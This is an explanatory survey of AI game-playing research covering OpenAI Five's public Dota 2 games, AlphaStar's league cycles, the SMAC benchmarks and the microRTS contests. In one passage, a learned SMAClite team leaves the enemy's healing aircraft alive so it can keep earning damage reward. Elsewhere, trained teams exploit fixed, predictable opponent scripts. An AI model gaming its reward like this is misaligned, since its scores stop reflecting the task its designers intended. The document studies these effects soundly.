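OpenAI ran the kind of open test that AlphaStar never had, in Dota 2, a game from a genre that grew out of RTS games. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one hero with special abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and buy equipment, but players don't build an economy or an army. Dota 2 has fog of war and long games, like StarCraft, but it also requires teamwork.

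*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one network to control its heroes. It learned without human replays, playing against its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Its reward included signals such as gold and deaths as well as victory, which made learning much easier than with AlphaStar's reward, which was based only on the game's result.

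The developers also simplified the task. They limited games to 17 of the 117 heroes, excluded items that let a player control several units, and used hand-written rules to buy equipment. OpenAI Five therefore combined scripted rules with a neural network, though the network made most of the decisions. On April 13, 2019, the system beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

From April 18 to 21, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether inventive opponents could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team left before the end, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without these games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

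But the 42 losses were spread very unevenly, and only 29 teams won at all. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team accounted for ten of the losses and that three others won three games in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins got them consecutively, consistently using split-pushing, which means attacking in several places to divide the defenders.

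If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, a run of ten wins would be practically impossible, so the team that managed one had found a repeatable way to win. Its success hardly affects the average because the typical team played only two or three games and had little time to search for a weakness. The same network could have had a much lower win rate in a longer event, or in one where teams shared their methods.

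OpenAI Five's average result shows that it was very strong against the general public, and the ten wins against it show that it was exploitable. AlphaStar's 90 final ladder games can show only its average strength, not whether it was exploitable. OpenAI stressed that people could knowingly interact with its system, which allowed them to search for weaknesses.

### What the league data say about cycles

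AlphaStar's league is also useful for studying non-transitivity because it contains many players of very different strength. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, which is a specialist player, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which trained to beat everyone. There are more possible trios with exploiters than without, but not enough to explain the difference. Unlike the exploiters, the main agents formed a fairly clear order of strength.

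*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this pattern is common. It pictures a game as a spinning top whose height stands for skill and whose width stands for the number of cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is wider in the middle, where many styles beat some opponents and lose to others. Near the top, most styles lose too often because of their weaknesses, so fewer remain and skill matters more.

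Nash clustering measures the width. It first finds the mixture of players that no player can beat on average, as in Nash averaging, and puts every player in that mixture into one group. It then removes this group and repeats the process with the rest. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the first group is A, B and C and the second is D alone. Large groups mean many cycles at that level of skill.

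In samples from several real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the groups were largest at middling strength, as they were in the league data. But DeepMind trained the league's players starting from human strategies and deliberately created exploiters, so the data are better evidence about the league than about StarCraft as a whole. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analysed results between 888 league players with another method and found broadly the same pattern, but it has the same limitation. *JiangJun* (2023) provides more independent support, as it found the most cycles at middle ratings in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess between people.

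Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that games like StarCraft contain very long cycles. Their proof uses artificial players that signal an identity number through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prepared list. Ten minutes of StarCraft is enough time to send at least 36,000 bits, which allows a cycle of $2^{36000}$ players. Because nobody would play like this, the proof doesn't show that good players often form cycles, only that a training method can't realistically go through all of them.

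The learning experiments used a small population of players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. With too few players, training cycled without reaching the strongest players. Above a certain population size, it nearly always reached them. This helps explain why AlphaStar's league kept so many old opponents, and why a player that is already strong from imitating people might need fewer.

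If the spinning top hypothesis is right, rankings of mid-level bots are the least reliable, because their order depends heavily on which playing styles are in the pool. The cycle through the top ten bots at AIIDE 2017 would fit this hypothesis, since those bots were well below the best human players.

### Elo and Nash averaging in a league

Hundreds of outdated players in a league can distort Elo ratings, much as copies of one player do. Nash averaging instead counts only the opponents in its unbeatable mixture of players. DeepMind used this mixture to choose its players for the December matches, and in the later league also used it to check progress. One player entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely overtaken it. Old players repeatedly returning to the mixture would have suggested cycling.

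Real results can make Elo ratings misleading even without hundreds of weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from Go involving two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The "value" version chose moves by judging positions, and the "policy" version by predicting good moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
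| Value against policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues also propose, adds two numbers per player to describe its style, and it gives the right favourite in all three. It is better for predicting a particular match, while Nash averaging is more useful for deciding which players to keep as test opponents.

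The unbeatable mixture depends completely on which players are in the pool. In December the mixture was hard for anyone in the league to beat, but the league did not include MaNa. A small change in results can also abruptly shift the mixture's weight from several players to one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) develops a rating for games with more than two players that can't be distorted by adding copies of a player, but this rating is also limited to the results it is given.

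### Training with less, and without new games

Few groups could afford to repeat DeepMind's training run. The best-known attempt at a cheaper one is Tencent's TStarBot-X, which also combined imitation learning with league training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that the agent won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players after 55 to 57 days of league training. Every game was Zerg against Zerg, and one of the players took part on two dates. This is good evidence of high-level play in one match-up, but it can't be compared directly with AlphaStar's results, which covered three races and many more opponents. *Adaptive Command* (2025), a study of StarCraft II players that use language models, also cites SCC, which its developers presented as a more efficient learner, and mini-AlphaStar, a smaller version of AlphaStar.

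AlphaStar Unplugged (2023) is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of recorded games and plays no new ones during training. Researchers therefore don't have to run thousands of copies of StarCraft II at once, and they can all start from the same data. The original imitation network learned from human replays alone and beat 84% of ranked players. But a network that never plays during training can't discover how opponents would respond to its mistakes, as AlphaStar did by playing against the exploiters.

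*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) says that training still takes a lot of computing power despite TStarBot-X, and points to smaller networks designed for limited hardware. In its own approach, a network learns which hand-written script a group of units should follow in battle, much as TStarBot1's network chose among macro actions. ToraxXx's Warcraft III player shows that one desktop computer can now be enough to train a learned policy, at least to beat a built-in AI.

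## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge: learned teams against a scripted opponent

Another way to reduce the computation needed for training is to study single battles instead of the full game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of these battles, usually called SMAC. Two small armies fight, without gathering resources or building anything, until one is dead or time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat for the learned side.

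AlphaStar commanded its whole army with one network. In SMAC, each unit makes its own decisions from what it can see, and units can't send each other messages. A unit knows the position, health and type of any other unit within a distance of nine, but it can't tell whether a teammate it no longer sees is far away or dead. At each step it moves in one of four directions, stops, or attacks a particular enemy within a distance of six.

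During training, the algorithm may use complete information about the battle. Samvelyan and colleagues had in mind teams such as autonomous drones, which can practise together in a simulator but must later rely on their own sensors.

Each battle requires a skill that human players also practise. Three Stalkers facing five Zealots have to kite them for most of the battle. On the map "corridor", six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them.

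### How scores rose

The team compared several learning algorithms, of which QMIX did best. In QMIX, each unit $a$ has a network that estimates a value $Q_a$ for each action, and another network combines these into a value $Q_{tot}$ for the team. Its weights can't be negative, so

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \geq 0$$

for every unit. If each unit picks the action with its own highest value, the team then also gets the highest $Q_{tot}$, and nobody has to search through all combinations of actions. Training uses the team's shared reward for damage, kills and victory.

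The table gives win rates in percent for QMIX, IQL (in which each unit learns separately), and a simple script that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until that enemy dies.

| Battle | Simple script | IQL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each | 90 | 75 | 99 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 81 | 21 | 97 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 42 | 10 | 97 |
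| 10 Marines v 11 | 12 | 34 | 97 |
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 0 | 45 | 87 |
| 5 Marines v 6 | 0 | 49 | 70 |
| 27 Marines v 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 Zealots v 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simple script never won on nine of the 14 maps, which Samvelyan and colleagues took as evidence that the battles require more than concentrating fire. The script also outperformed IQL on three of the maps in the table, so a learned team could seem successful there while doing worse than a one-line rule.

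Before SMAC, researchers in cooperative learning had mostly tested their algorithms on toy problems of their own design, which made progress hard to measure. Samvelyan and colleagues released their learning code along with the battles, and asked users not to change the maps, the opponent or what the units could see, so that scores would be comparable. A training run took 8 to 16 hours on consumer graphics cards.

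By late 2022 more than 600 papers had cited SMAC, and the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) argued that these scores showed much less than they appeared to. Three of SMAC's original designers, including Samvelyan, co-wrote the paper.

### Winning by the clock

Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies, in which each unit's network received only the time step and the unit's identity number. Without information about enemies, teammates or the unit's own health, the network could learn little more than a timetable of moves and attacks. For comparison, they trained ordinary policies that received the usual observations as well. They used QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams in which a value network receives information about the whole battle during training. They ran open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO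 had not fully solved.

The paper plots the win rates as training curves, and its text sorts the maps roughly as follows.

| Result for the open-loop policies | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each; the same with a Colossus; 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings each |
| Worse than with observations, but still won often | 8 Marines v 9; 27 Marines v 30 |
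| QMIX did well | 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings; a mixed Terran army v a larger one |
| No good policy with either algorithm | 5 Marines v 6; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v 3 and 6; 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots; corridor |

A fixed timetable of actions can win because a SMAC battle is nearly the same every time. The same units start in the same places, and the opponent is very predictable. Samvelyan and colleagues had described the opponent as StarCraft II's built-in AI at level 7. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this after watching some battles. On three maps, they let units act at random and changed the difficulty level while keeping the random seed fixed. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places, and removing the AI player altogether did not change them.

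Each map file gives the enemy units a single order to march to a given point, usually where the learned team starts, and attack anything on the way. Otherwise, they only target automatically, as StarCraft units do by default. Beating level 7 in SMAC therefore doesn't imply that a learned team could beat the level 7 opponent that TStarBots and AlphaStar faced, which also runs an economy and chooses when to attack.

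The open-loop policies still had some indirect information about the enemy, because SMAC lets a unit attack only targets in range and the policies kept this restriction. Suppose a network gives a very high probability to attacking enemy 3 and most of the rest to moving east. The unit will walk east until enemy 3 comes into range, then start shooting, even though the network never receives the enemy's position. Some of what looks like a memorised timetable could therefore be a reaction to the enemy's arrival, which weakens the claim that memory alone is enough. But the policies received no information about which units were wounded, and good focus fire often depends on that.

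A second experiment supports the main conclusion without this problem. Ellis and colleagues took QMIX teams trained with normal observations and trained another network to predict their value estimates during a battle. When the network's only input was the time step, its typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and about 15% at its worst. Battles on the same map went so similarly that the time step was nearly enough to predict how well the team was doing.

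On the maps where open-loop policies did just as well as ordinary ones, a win isn't evidence that a team used its observations. The ordinary policies may still have used them, even though they didn't need to.

### Random armies and starting positions

SMACv2 randomizes the armies and starting positions for every battle. In a Protoss army, for example, each unit has a 45% chance of being a Stalker, 45% of being a Zealot and 10% of being a Colossus. Both sides get the same army, apart from any extra enemy units. Sometimes the armies start as mirror images on opposite sides of the map, and sometimes the enemy surrounds the learned team.

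Ellis and colleagues also replaced the uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit type's real ones, but set a minimum attack range of two. Their benchmark has 15 maps, five for each race, with five to 20 units on the learned team.

Four algorithms trained on each map for 10 million steps. The learned teams had moderate success when the armies were the same size, but seldom won when the enemy had extra units, especially with 20 units against 23. The open-loop policy did not learn to play well on any of the maps. Hiding all observations added 12 to 18 percentage points of error when predicting the value estimates in the five-unit battles, compared with at most 7 in the original battles.

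To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from the five-unit battles. With fixed starting positions, MAPPO again won nearly 100% of the time. Using only one type of unit also made most battles easier, while the realistic ranges had only a small effect. The original scores had thus depended heavily on where the units started, which has little to do with cooperation.

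SMACv2 is a good test of whether a team can handle a new battle of a familiar kind. It draws the same unit types with the same probabilities in training and testing, and the opponent is as simple as before. Ellis and colleagues saw enemy units chase the learned team so readily that it could lure them out of position. In battles with many Banelings, which explode to damage everything nearby, teams learned to spread out and hide in the corners, a tactic that could win the battle if the enemy's Banelings blew themselves up.

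### Changing the opponent's script

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, found that many algorithms used a similar trick to "solve" a difficult original SMAC map, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. The learned team hides while the enemy marches to the learned team's starting point. Some enemy Zealots stop there with nothing to attack, and the team then kills the enemy units separately.

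Small changes to the opponent can also lower win rates. On the map with ten Marines against 11, Deng and colleagues wrote one script that attacked the nearest unit and another that attacked the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat either script in nearly every battle. But when the opponent chose between them at random, QMIX won 37% of battles and MAPPO 39% after the same amount of training.

The two scripts call for opposite reactions. A wounded Marine should step back if the enemy targets the closest unit, but should draw the enemy's fire while the others attack if it targets the weakest. A team that plays against both scripts has to work out during each battle which one it is fighting.

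SMAC-Hard extends this idea to the 23 maps in the SMAC code. A language model wrote several opponent scripts for each map, and the game picks one at random at the start of each battle. Deng and colleagues ran two tests. In one, teams trained against these scripts for 10 million steps. In the other, teams trained for as long against the original opponent and then played against the new scripts without further training. The table gives win rates in percent for some maps and the average over all 23.

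| Battle | QMIX, trained on the scripts | QMIX, new to them | MAPPO, trained on the scripts | MAPPO, new to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines each | 99 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 25 Marines each | 78 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each | 41 | 5 | 87 | 12 |
| 2 Marines v 1 Zealot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers v 3 Zealots | 99 | 34 | 99 | 41 |
| 3 Stalkers v 4 Zealots | 79 | 75 | 99 | 45 |
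| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | 34 | 53 | 94 | 54 |
| Corridor | 31 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Average of 23 maps | 58 | 12 | 57 | 11 |

According to Deng and colleagues, nearly all these algorithms approach a 100% win rate against the original opponent within 10 million training steps. Against scripts they had not trained against, QMIX won no battles on 12 of the maps, and MAPPO won none on 13.

The battle between two Marines and a Zealot shows how a policy can depend on one behavior of the opponent. The original Zealot turns on whichever Marine is attacking it, so the Marines can take turns shooting and keep it walking back and forth. Under the new scripts, the Zealot picks one Marine and stays with it, so that Marine has to keep running while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms learned to do this, even when they trained against the new scripts.

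The Stalker battles show the opposite. Teams trained against four or five Zealots mostly did better against the new scripts than teams trained against three. Deng and colleagues explain that Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking directly, but must learn kiting to beat larger groups, and kiting works against almost any slow, short-range enemy. So training against one simple opponent can produce a general skill if the battle can't be won without it.

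QMIX did better against five Zealots when it had never trained against the new scripts (53%) than when it had (34%). It could evidently learn a way to beat these scripts, but not reliably from games against a changing opponent. Low scores after training on SMAC-Hard therefore partly reflect how hard it is to learn there.

Some of the drops are suspiciously large. With three Marines on each side, a team that fights sensibly ought to win a fair share of battles against any script, yet QMIX went from nearly always winning to winning 1% of the time. SMAC-Hard also changed the map files and how the game handles orders from both sides, which may have disrupted the trained teams. Testing them against the old marching order in the new setup would separate these effects. It is still hard to blame the setup for everything, because results differed between maps and the setup was the same for the Stalkers.

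### Scripts written by a language model

Language models can also write scripts to control the side that a learned team usually plays. Deng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-R1*, used a large DeepSeek model to propose tactics for a battle, turn them into a Python script, and suggest corrections after test battles.

The resulting scripts won all ten test battles on 17 of the 23 maps and nine of ten on two more. They won none on the remaining four, including the maps that pit five Marines against six Marines and six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. On the corridor map, the first winning script came after 17 rounds of writing. In 2019, QMIX had a 1% win rate on that map after training for millions of steps.

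A team that wins ten battles out of ten could have a true win rate of about 75%. The conditions were also easier than for the networks. One script commands the whole team, so the units don't have to coordinate from separate views. The language model is also told in advance where the enemy starts and which point it will attack. Learned teams can discover these facts during training, since they never change.

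Deng and colleagues argue that the scripts carry over to other battles. For instance, a script for eight Marines on each side also works with three, and one for three Stalkers against four Zealots also works against three or five. The number of units changes in these examples, but the opponent still follows the same order, so they don't show how the scripts would do against the opponents in SMAC-Hard, which a similar language model pipeline wrote.

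The team also trained a much smaller model to write scripts, partly by using the scripts' win rates as a reward. The model found scripts for two of the four unsolved maps, with best win rates of 70% and 100% in short tests. It made no progress on the other two in this stage of training.

### Scores in 2026

*MAGIC* (2026) compares a new learning method of that name with five others on five SMAC maps and one SMACv2 map. The table also includes QMIX's 2019 results.

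| Battle | QMIX in 2019 | QMIX in 2026 | MAPPO in 2026 | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 97 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| 5 Marines v 6 | 70 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| Mixed Terran army v a larger one | 69 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | 3 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| Corridor | 1 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units each | – | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

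MAGIC had the best score on every map, but its scores are not necessarily records. On the corridor map, QMIX and MAPPO scored well below the near-perfect results that other researchers had reported years earlier, so the training runs in this comparison were probably shorter or used different settings. The original maps leave little room to improve on those earlier results, but SMACv2 leaves much more. *MASTARS* (2026) also reports that QMIX stayed well short of a 100% win rate on SMACv2.

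Good results on SMAC don't guarantee good results on SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) introduces a method that did not match its SMAC results on SMACv2. However, its SMACv2 runs were much shorter than those of the competing algorithms, so this is weak evidence about the method itself.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a higher reward in SMACv2 doesn't always mean a higher win rate, and treats reward as the better measure because the algorithms are trained to maximise it. Reward is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but it can be a poor guide to how well a team plays. In SMAClite, Michalski and colleagues' simplified copy of SMAC, one team left the enemy's healing aircraft until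 last. The aircraft kept healing the other enemies, so the team could damage them again and earn an average reward of 24.6, compared with 20 for destroying each enemy once.

More studies now vary the opponent. *MARPO* (2025) uses SMAC-Hard because the limited opponents in the original SMAC encourage overfitting, and *SLICR* (2026) adds trained teams to its opponents. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle fixed and changes several aspects of the enemy's behaviour at once. SMACv2 instead tests new armies and positions, as the paper points out, so a team could do well on either test and fail the other.

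### Have the units learned to cooperate?

Samvelyan and colleagues designed SMAC to test whether separate units could learn to work together, not to measure skill at StarCraft II. They said that its restrictions made it unsuitable for training players of the full game. The SMAC-Hard results show that researchers still have to consider which opponents to test against, because the enemy's script determines what the team has to learn. Samvelyan and colleagues had found cooperative problems attractive partly because they thought such problems avoided this question.

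Winning some of the battles does take teamwork. Zealots blocking a passage, for example, have to stand next to each other, because one that wanders off leaves a gap. But even an open-loop team can coordinate in this sense, since its units can follow a learned sequence of actions without observing each other. The original maps rarely test whether a unit can adjust when a teammate does something unexpected. The units also usually share one network, so they have only played alongside copies of themselves.

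The reward may also make cooperation easier than it looks. According to *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point*, SMAC and SMACv2 nearly satisfy QMIX's assumption that whatever raises one unit's value also raises the team's. A method designed for problems that violate this assumption won about as often as QMIX on SMACv2.

Ellis and colleagues added a more direct test to SMACv2, in which six units fight five. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it as usual, but in the hardest version its teammates can't see that enemy unless the first unit dies. They also removed the restriction that had revealed which enemies were in range. To concentrate fire, a unit now has to infer where hidden enemies are from its teammates' behaviour, or make its own behaviour informative to them.

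QMIX and MAPPO won nearly all their battles in several cases when every unit could see every enemy in range, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first unit could. Giving each teammate a 50% chance of seeing an enemy hardly helped. Some drop in win rate is unavoidable with so much less information, and nobody knows how well a perfect team would do, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly the units cooperate.

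## microRTS: scripts, search and neural networks in one small game

SMAC made StarCraft II easier to study by leaving out the economy. microRTS, a game that Santiago Ontañón wrote for research, keeps the economy but shrinks the rest of the game. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and fight on a grid that is often only 8 or 16 squares wide. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) lists six types of unit and building. Bases store resources and train Workers, which gather resources, construct buildings and can also fight. Barracks train Light, Heavy and Ranged soldiers.

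### The contest and its maps

An annual microRTS contest began in 2017. Its purpose, according to *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018), was to get people to work on the research problems of RTS games without the engineering that StarCraft requires. Entrants also get a simulator, so a bot can copy the current state of the game, try out a plan and see where it leads. A StarCraft bot can do this only with a substitute such as SparCraft.

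In the microRTS AI competition, every bot plays every other bot on a set of maps, and a draw counts as half a win. Under the competition's *General Rules* (2025), a bot has 100 milliseconds of computing time per game cycle. It may also spend an hour on any map that is new to it, for example playing simulated games, and save the results for later games on that map.

The organisers publish some maps beforehand and keep others hidden, to stop people from writing a separate plan for each map. But only results on the published maps count towards the ranking, because the organisers know the hidden maps and want to enter their own bots. The winner is therefore the bot that does best on maps its author could prepare for.

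Earlier contests had extra tracks with fog of war or random events. *microPhantom* (2020), which describes a bot from the 2018 and 2019 contests, says these tracks pushed entrants to go beyond simple scripts. Few people entered them, and by 2024 the microRTS AI competition (2024) offered only the "classic" track, in which both players see the whole map and nothing happens by chance. This suits scripts because they don't need to scout or guess.

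### How a worker rush wins

The simplest good script is WorkerRush. It keeps one Worker gathering resources, trains more Workers while resources last, and sends the extra ones to attack the nearest enemy. LightRush builds a barracks, then sends out Light soldiers as soon as it has trained them. Saving up for the barracks leaves it with fewer units during the first fight, so it may lose before its first soldier appears.

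Both plans depend on distance. On a small map, Workers reach the enemy base within moments, but on a large one the opponent has time to prepare. Goodfriend (2024) reports in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* that WorkerRush still won 53% of its games against the whole field in the 2023 contest. Goodfriend found rushing to be a strong strategy on every published map except the largest (64 by 64 squares).

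Scripts won most of the first five contests: LightRush in 2017, CoacAI in 2020 and Mayari in 2021. The 2018 winner, Tiamat, used search. Goodfriend thinks neural networks may have been uncompetitive because they took so long to train and were hard to debug. They also had to run within 100 milliseconds without a graphics card, while scripts need almost none of that time.

As in Brood War, some pairs of scripts probably kept replaying the same games. In Goodfriend's figures for 2023, WorkerRush won 13% of its games as first player against both Mayari and another program, 2L. That matches winning every game on one of the eight maps and none on the other seven, as one would expect if the bots played the same game every time they met on a map. Each pair played 160 games, but some pairs probably played only 16 different ones, one from each side on each map.

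### Searching over scripts

A bot with a simulator could in principle look ahead as a chess program does, but even a small army has too many combinations of orders to try them all. NaiveMCTS, one of the organisers' baselines, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. It searches individual unit actions until its time runs out. In 2020 it finished ninth, one place behind WorkerRush.

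A more successful approach is to search among scripts. Churchill and Buro published one such method, Portfolio Greedy Search, for StarCraft combat in 2013. People write a few simple behaviours, such as attacking the closest enemy or keeping out of range. The program assigns one to each unit, then goes through the units one at a time, simulates each alternative and keeps the best. With ten units and three behaviours, one pass takes about 30 simulations.

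*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later versions of the idea. One chooses a script for each type of unit, so four types and three scripts give only 81 combinations, however large the army. Another lets a few units depart from the scripts while the rest follow them, so the search time goes to units that need precise control, such as those in a fight.

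The bot Droplet usually rushes with Workers, like WorkerRush, but uses tree search to improve the attack. In Leenders and colleagues' ranking of 13 bots, Droplet came seventh and WorkerRush ninth. The scripts Mayari and CoacAI came fifth and sixth, so a better hand-written plan helped at least as much as adding search to a simple one.

### Gym-µRTS: one map, one graphics card

*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) connected the game to standard reinforcement learning tools and trained a network to play the full game. The network receives 27 yes-or-no facts about each square, such as whether it holds an enemy Worker. In StarCraft II, workers sent to a mineral field keep mining on their own, but here the network must order every step, such as moving a Worker one square north, gathering, and walking back.

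An order consists of several choices, including the unit, the type of action and its direction or target. Listing every combination would give many millions of possible orders even on a 16 by 16 map. Huang and colleagues instead had the network make each choice separately, which requires only a few hundred outputs. They also masked impossible orders by setting their probability to zero. Goodfriend reports that the network won 82% of games with this masking and none without it. A different network design raised the win rate to 91%.

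The 91% is an average over 13 opponents, with 100 games against each. Two of these opponents act largely at random, and a third, PassiveAI, is also very weak. If the network won all its games against these three, it won about 88% against the other ten, which is still a strong result. The network took 63 hours to train on one machine with one graphics card, a tiny fraction of the computation AlphaStar needed.

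The network had played only one map, always from the top left corner. Since the map is symmetrical, rotating it would let the network play from the other corner, but wouldn't help on other maps. Huang and colleagues also trained each version four times and tested only the best of the four, so a network from a single training run would probably do worse.

Networks that trained only against CoacAI often lost to WorkerRush, a much simpler program. The team therefore ran 24 training games at once, 18 against CoacAI and two each against WorkerRush, LightRush and a near-random bot.

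Droplet, which was not among the training opponents, gave the finished network the most trouble. Droplet usually destroyed the network's first barracks, which other bots rarely did. The network then kept trying to build another until it ran out of resources. When it protected the first barracks, it usually won. So the network's weakness was one unfamiliar situation. Training against Droplet might have fixed this, but Droplet's search would have slowed training considerably.

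Huang and colleagues rewarded the network for gathering resources, producing units and attacking, as well as for winning. The four training runs collected similar amounts of this reward but could differ greatly in how often they won, so total reward was a poor guide to how well a network played.

### RAISocketAI

In 2023, Scott Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the contest in six editions. It chooses among seven networks based on the map and the computer's speed.

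Goodfriend began with self-play, which Huang and colleagues had found unhelpful. Goodfriend traced this at least partly to a bug in their program, which labelled unclaimed resources as the opponent's property when the network played second. After fixing the bug, Goodfriend trained a network in several stages.

| Stage | Maps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play against current and older versions | Five, up to 16 by 16 | 91% overall, but 20% against CoacAI |
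| Three rounds with half the games against CoacAI, later CoacAI and Mayari | The same five | 98% overall, about 90% against each of the two |
| Further training on one map at a time | 9 by 8, 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 | Over 90% on each |
| Separate, faster networks for large maps | Up to 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 | 40%, with no wins against CoacAI or Mayari |

Through self-play alone, the network had learned to beat most of the bots but not the best script. Goodfriend at first mainly rewarded useful steps such as producing soldiers, then gradually shifted the reward to winning.

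The third stage mattered most on the 32 by 32 map, where the network from the second stage had won less than 10% of its games. Further training on that map raised its win rate above 90%. The network had already learned skills that were useful there but needed more training to apply them, so most of RAISocketAI's success on the larger maps came from training on each one individually. All the training took 70 days of computing on one graphics card.

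Goodfriend tested RAISocketAI without the contest's hardware limits, then compared the results with the contest results. The table gives win rates in percent. CoacAI was not one of the 2023 baselines, so its only figures come from Goodfriend's test.

| Map | CoacAI, own test | Mayari, own test | Mayari, contest | All contest opponents | The same, without outlying runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and Workers, 8 by 8 | 99 | 100 | 60 | 66 | 99 |
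| Four bases, 8 by 8 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Wall of resources, 9 by 8 | 93 | 99 | 70 | 84 | 97 |
| Bases and Workers, 16 by 16 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two bases, 16 by 16 | 99 | 100 | 80 | 75 | 93 |
| Double game, 24 by 24 | 94 | 100 | 75 | 80 | 98 |
| Distant resources, 32 by 32 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| BloodBath, 64 by 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 38 |
| Average | 83 | 87 | 65 | 74 | 84 |

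The time limit probably explains much of the drop. The organisers split the games on each map into separate runs, and on the first map RAISocketAI won nearly all its games in three runs and lost most of them in the other two. Its play should have been the same in every run, but a slower server would have made it miss the 100-millisecond limit, and it gave no orders on turns when it did. On the 32 by 32 map it probably also had to use a faster but weaker network, which had won only 58% of its games against Mayari and 23% against CoacAI in Goodfriend's own test.

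In the test without hardware limits, RAISocketAI won 98% of its BloodBath games against WorkerRush but none against LightRush, CoacAI or Mayari, so computing time was not the main problem on this map. Games there last thousands of cycles, and the map seems to favour building up an army before attacking, but a network that has learned to rush gets little reward while it is learning to wait.

RAISocketAI won the contest with 72%, ahead of ObiBotKenobi's 66%. Two baselines, Mayari (82%) and 2L (76%), scored higher but could not win under the rules. RAISocketAI beat both head to head, so the ranking depends on whether one counts results against the strongest opponents or against the whole field. Without the outlying runs, RAISocketAI might have matched Mayari on both measures.

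Goodfriend later used imitation learning to train networks on Mayari's games, because microRTS has no support for human players and so there were no human replays to copy. On BloodBath, imitation alone won 40% of games against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then added reinforcement learning, which raised the average win rate over all maps and opponents from 71% to 88% but lowered the BloodBath win rates to 5% against Mayari and 0% against CoacAI. On the two-base 16 by 16 map, the win rate against LightRush fell from 100% to 0%. Goodfriend suggests adding a penalty for moving away from the imitated play, as AlphaStar's training did.

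### The contests from 2024 to 2026

TMA, by Alessandro Mazza, won the microRTS competition in 2024. It is apparently not a reinforcement learning agent, so deep learning's win in 2023 did not settle which approach is better. But Leenders and colleagues rank RAISocketAI first and TMA second in their pool of agents.

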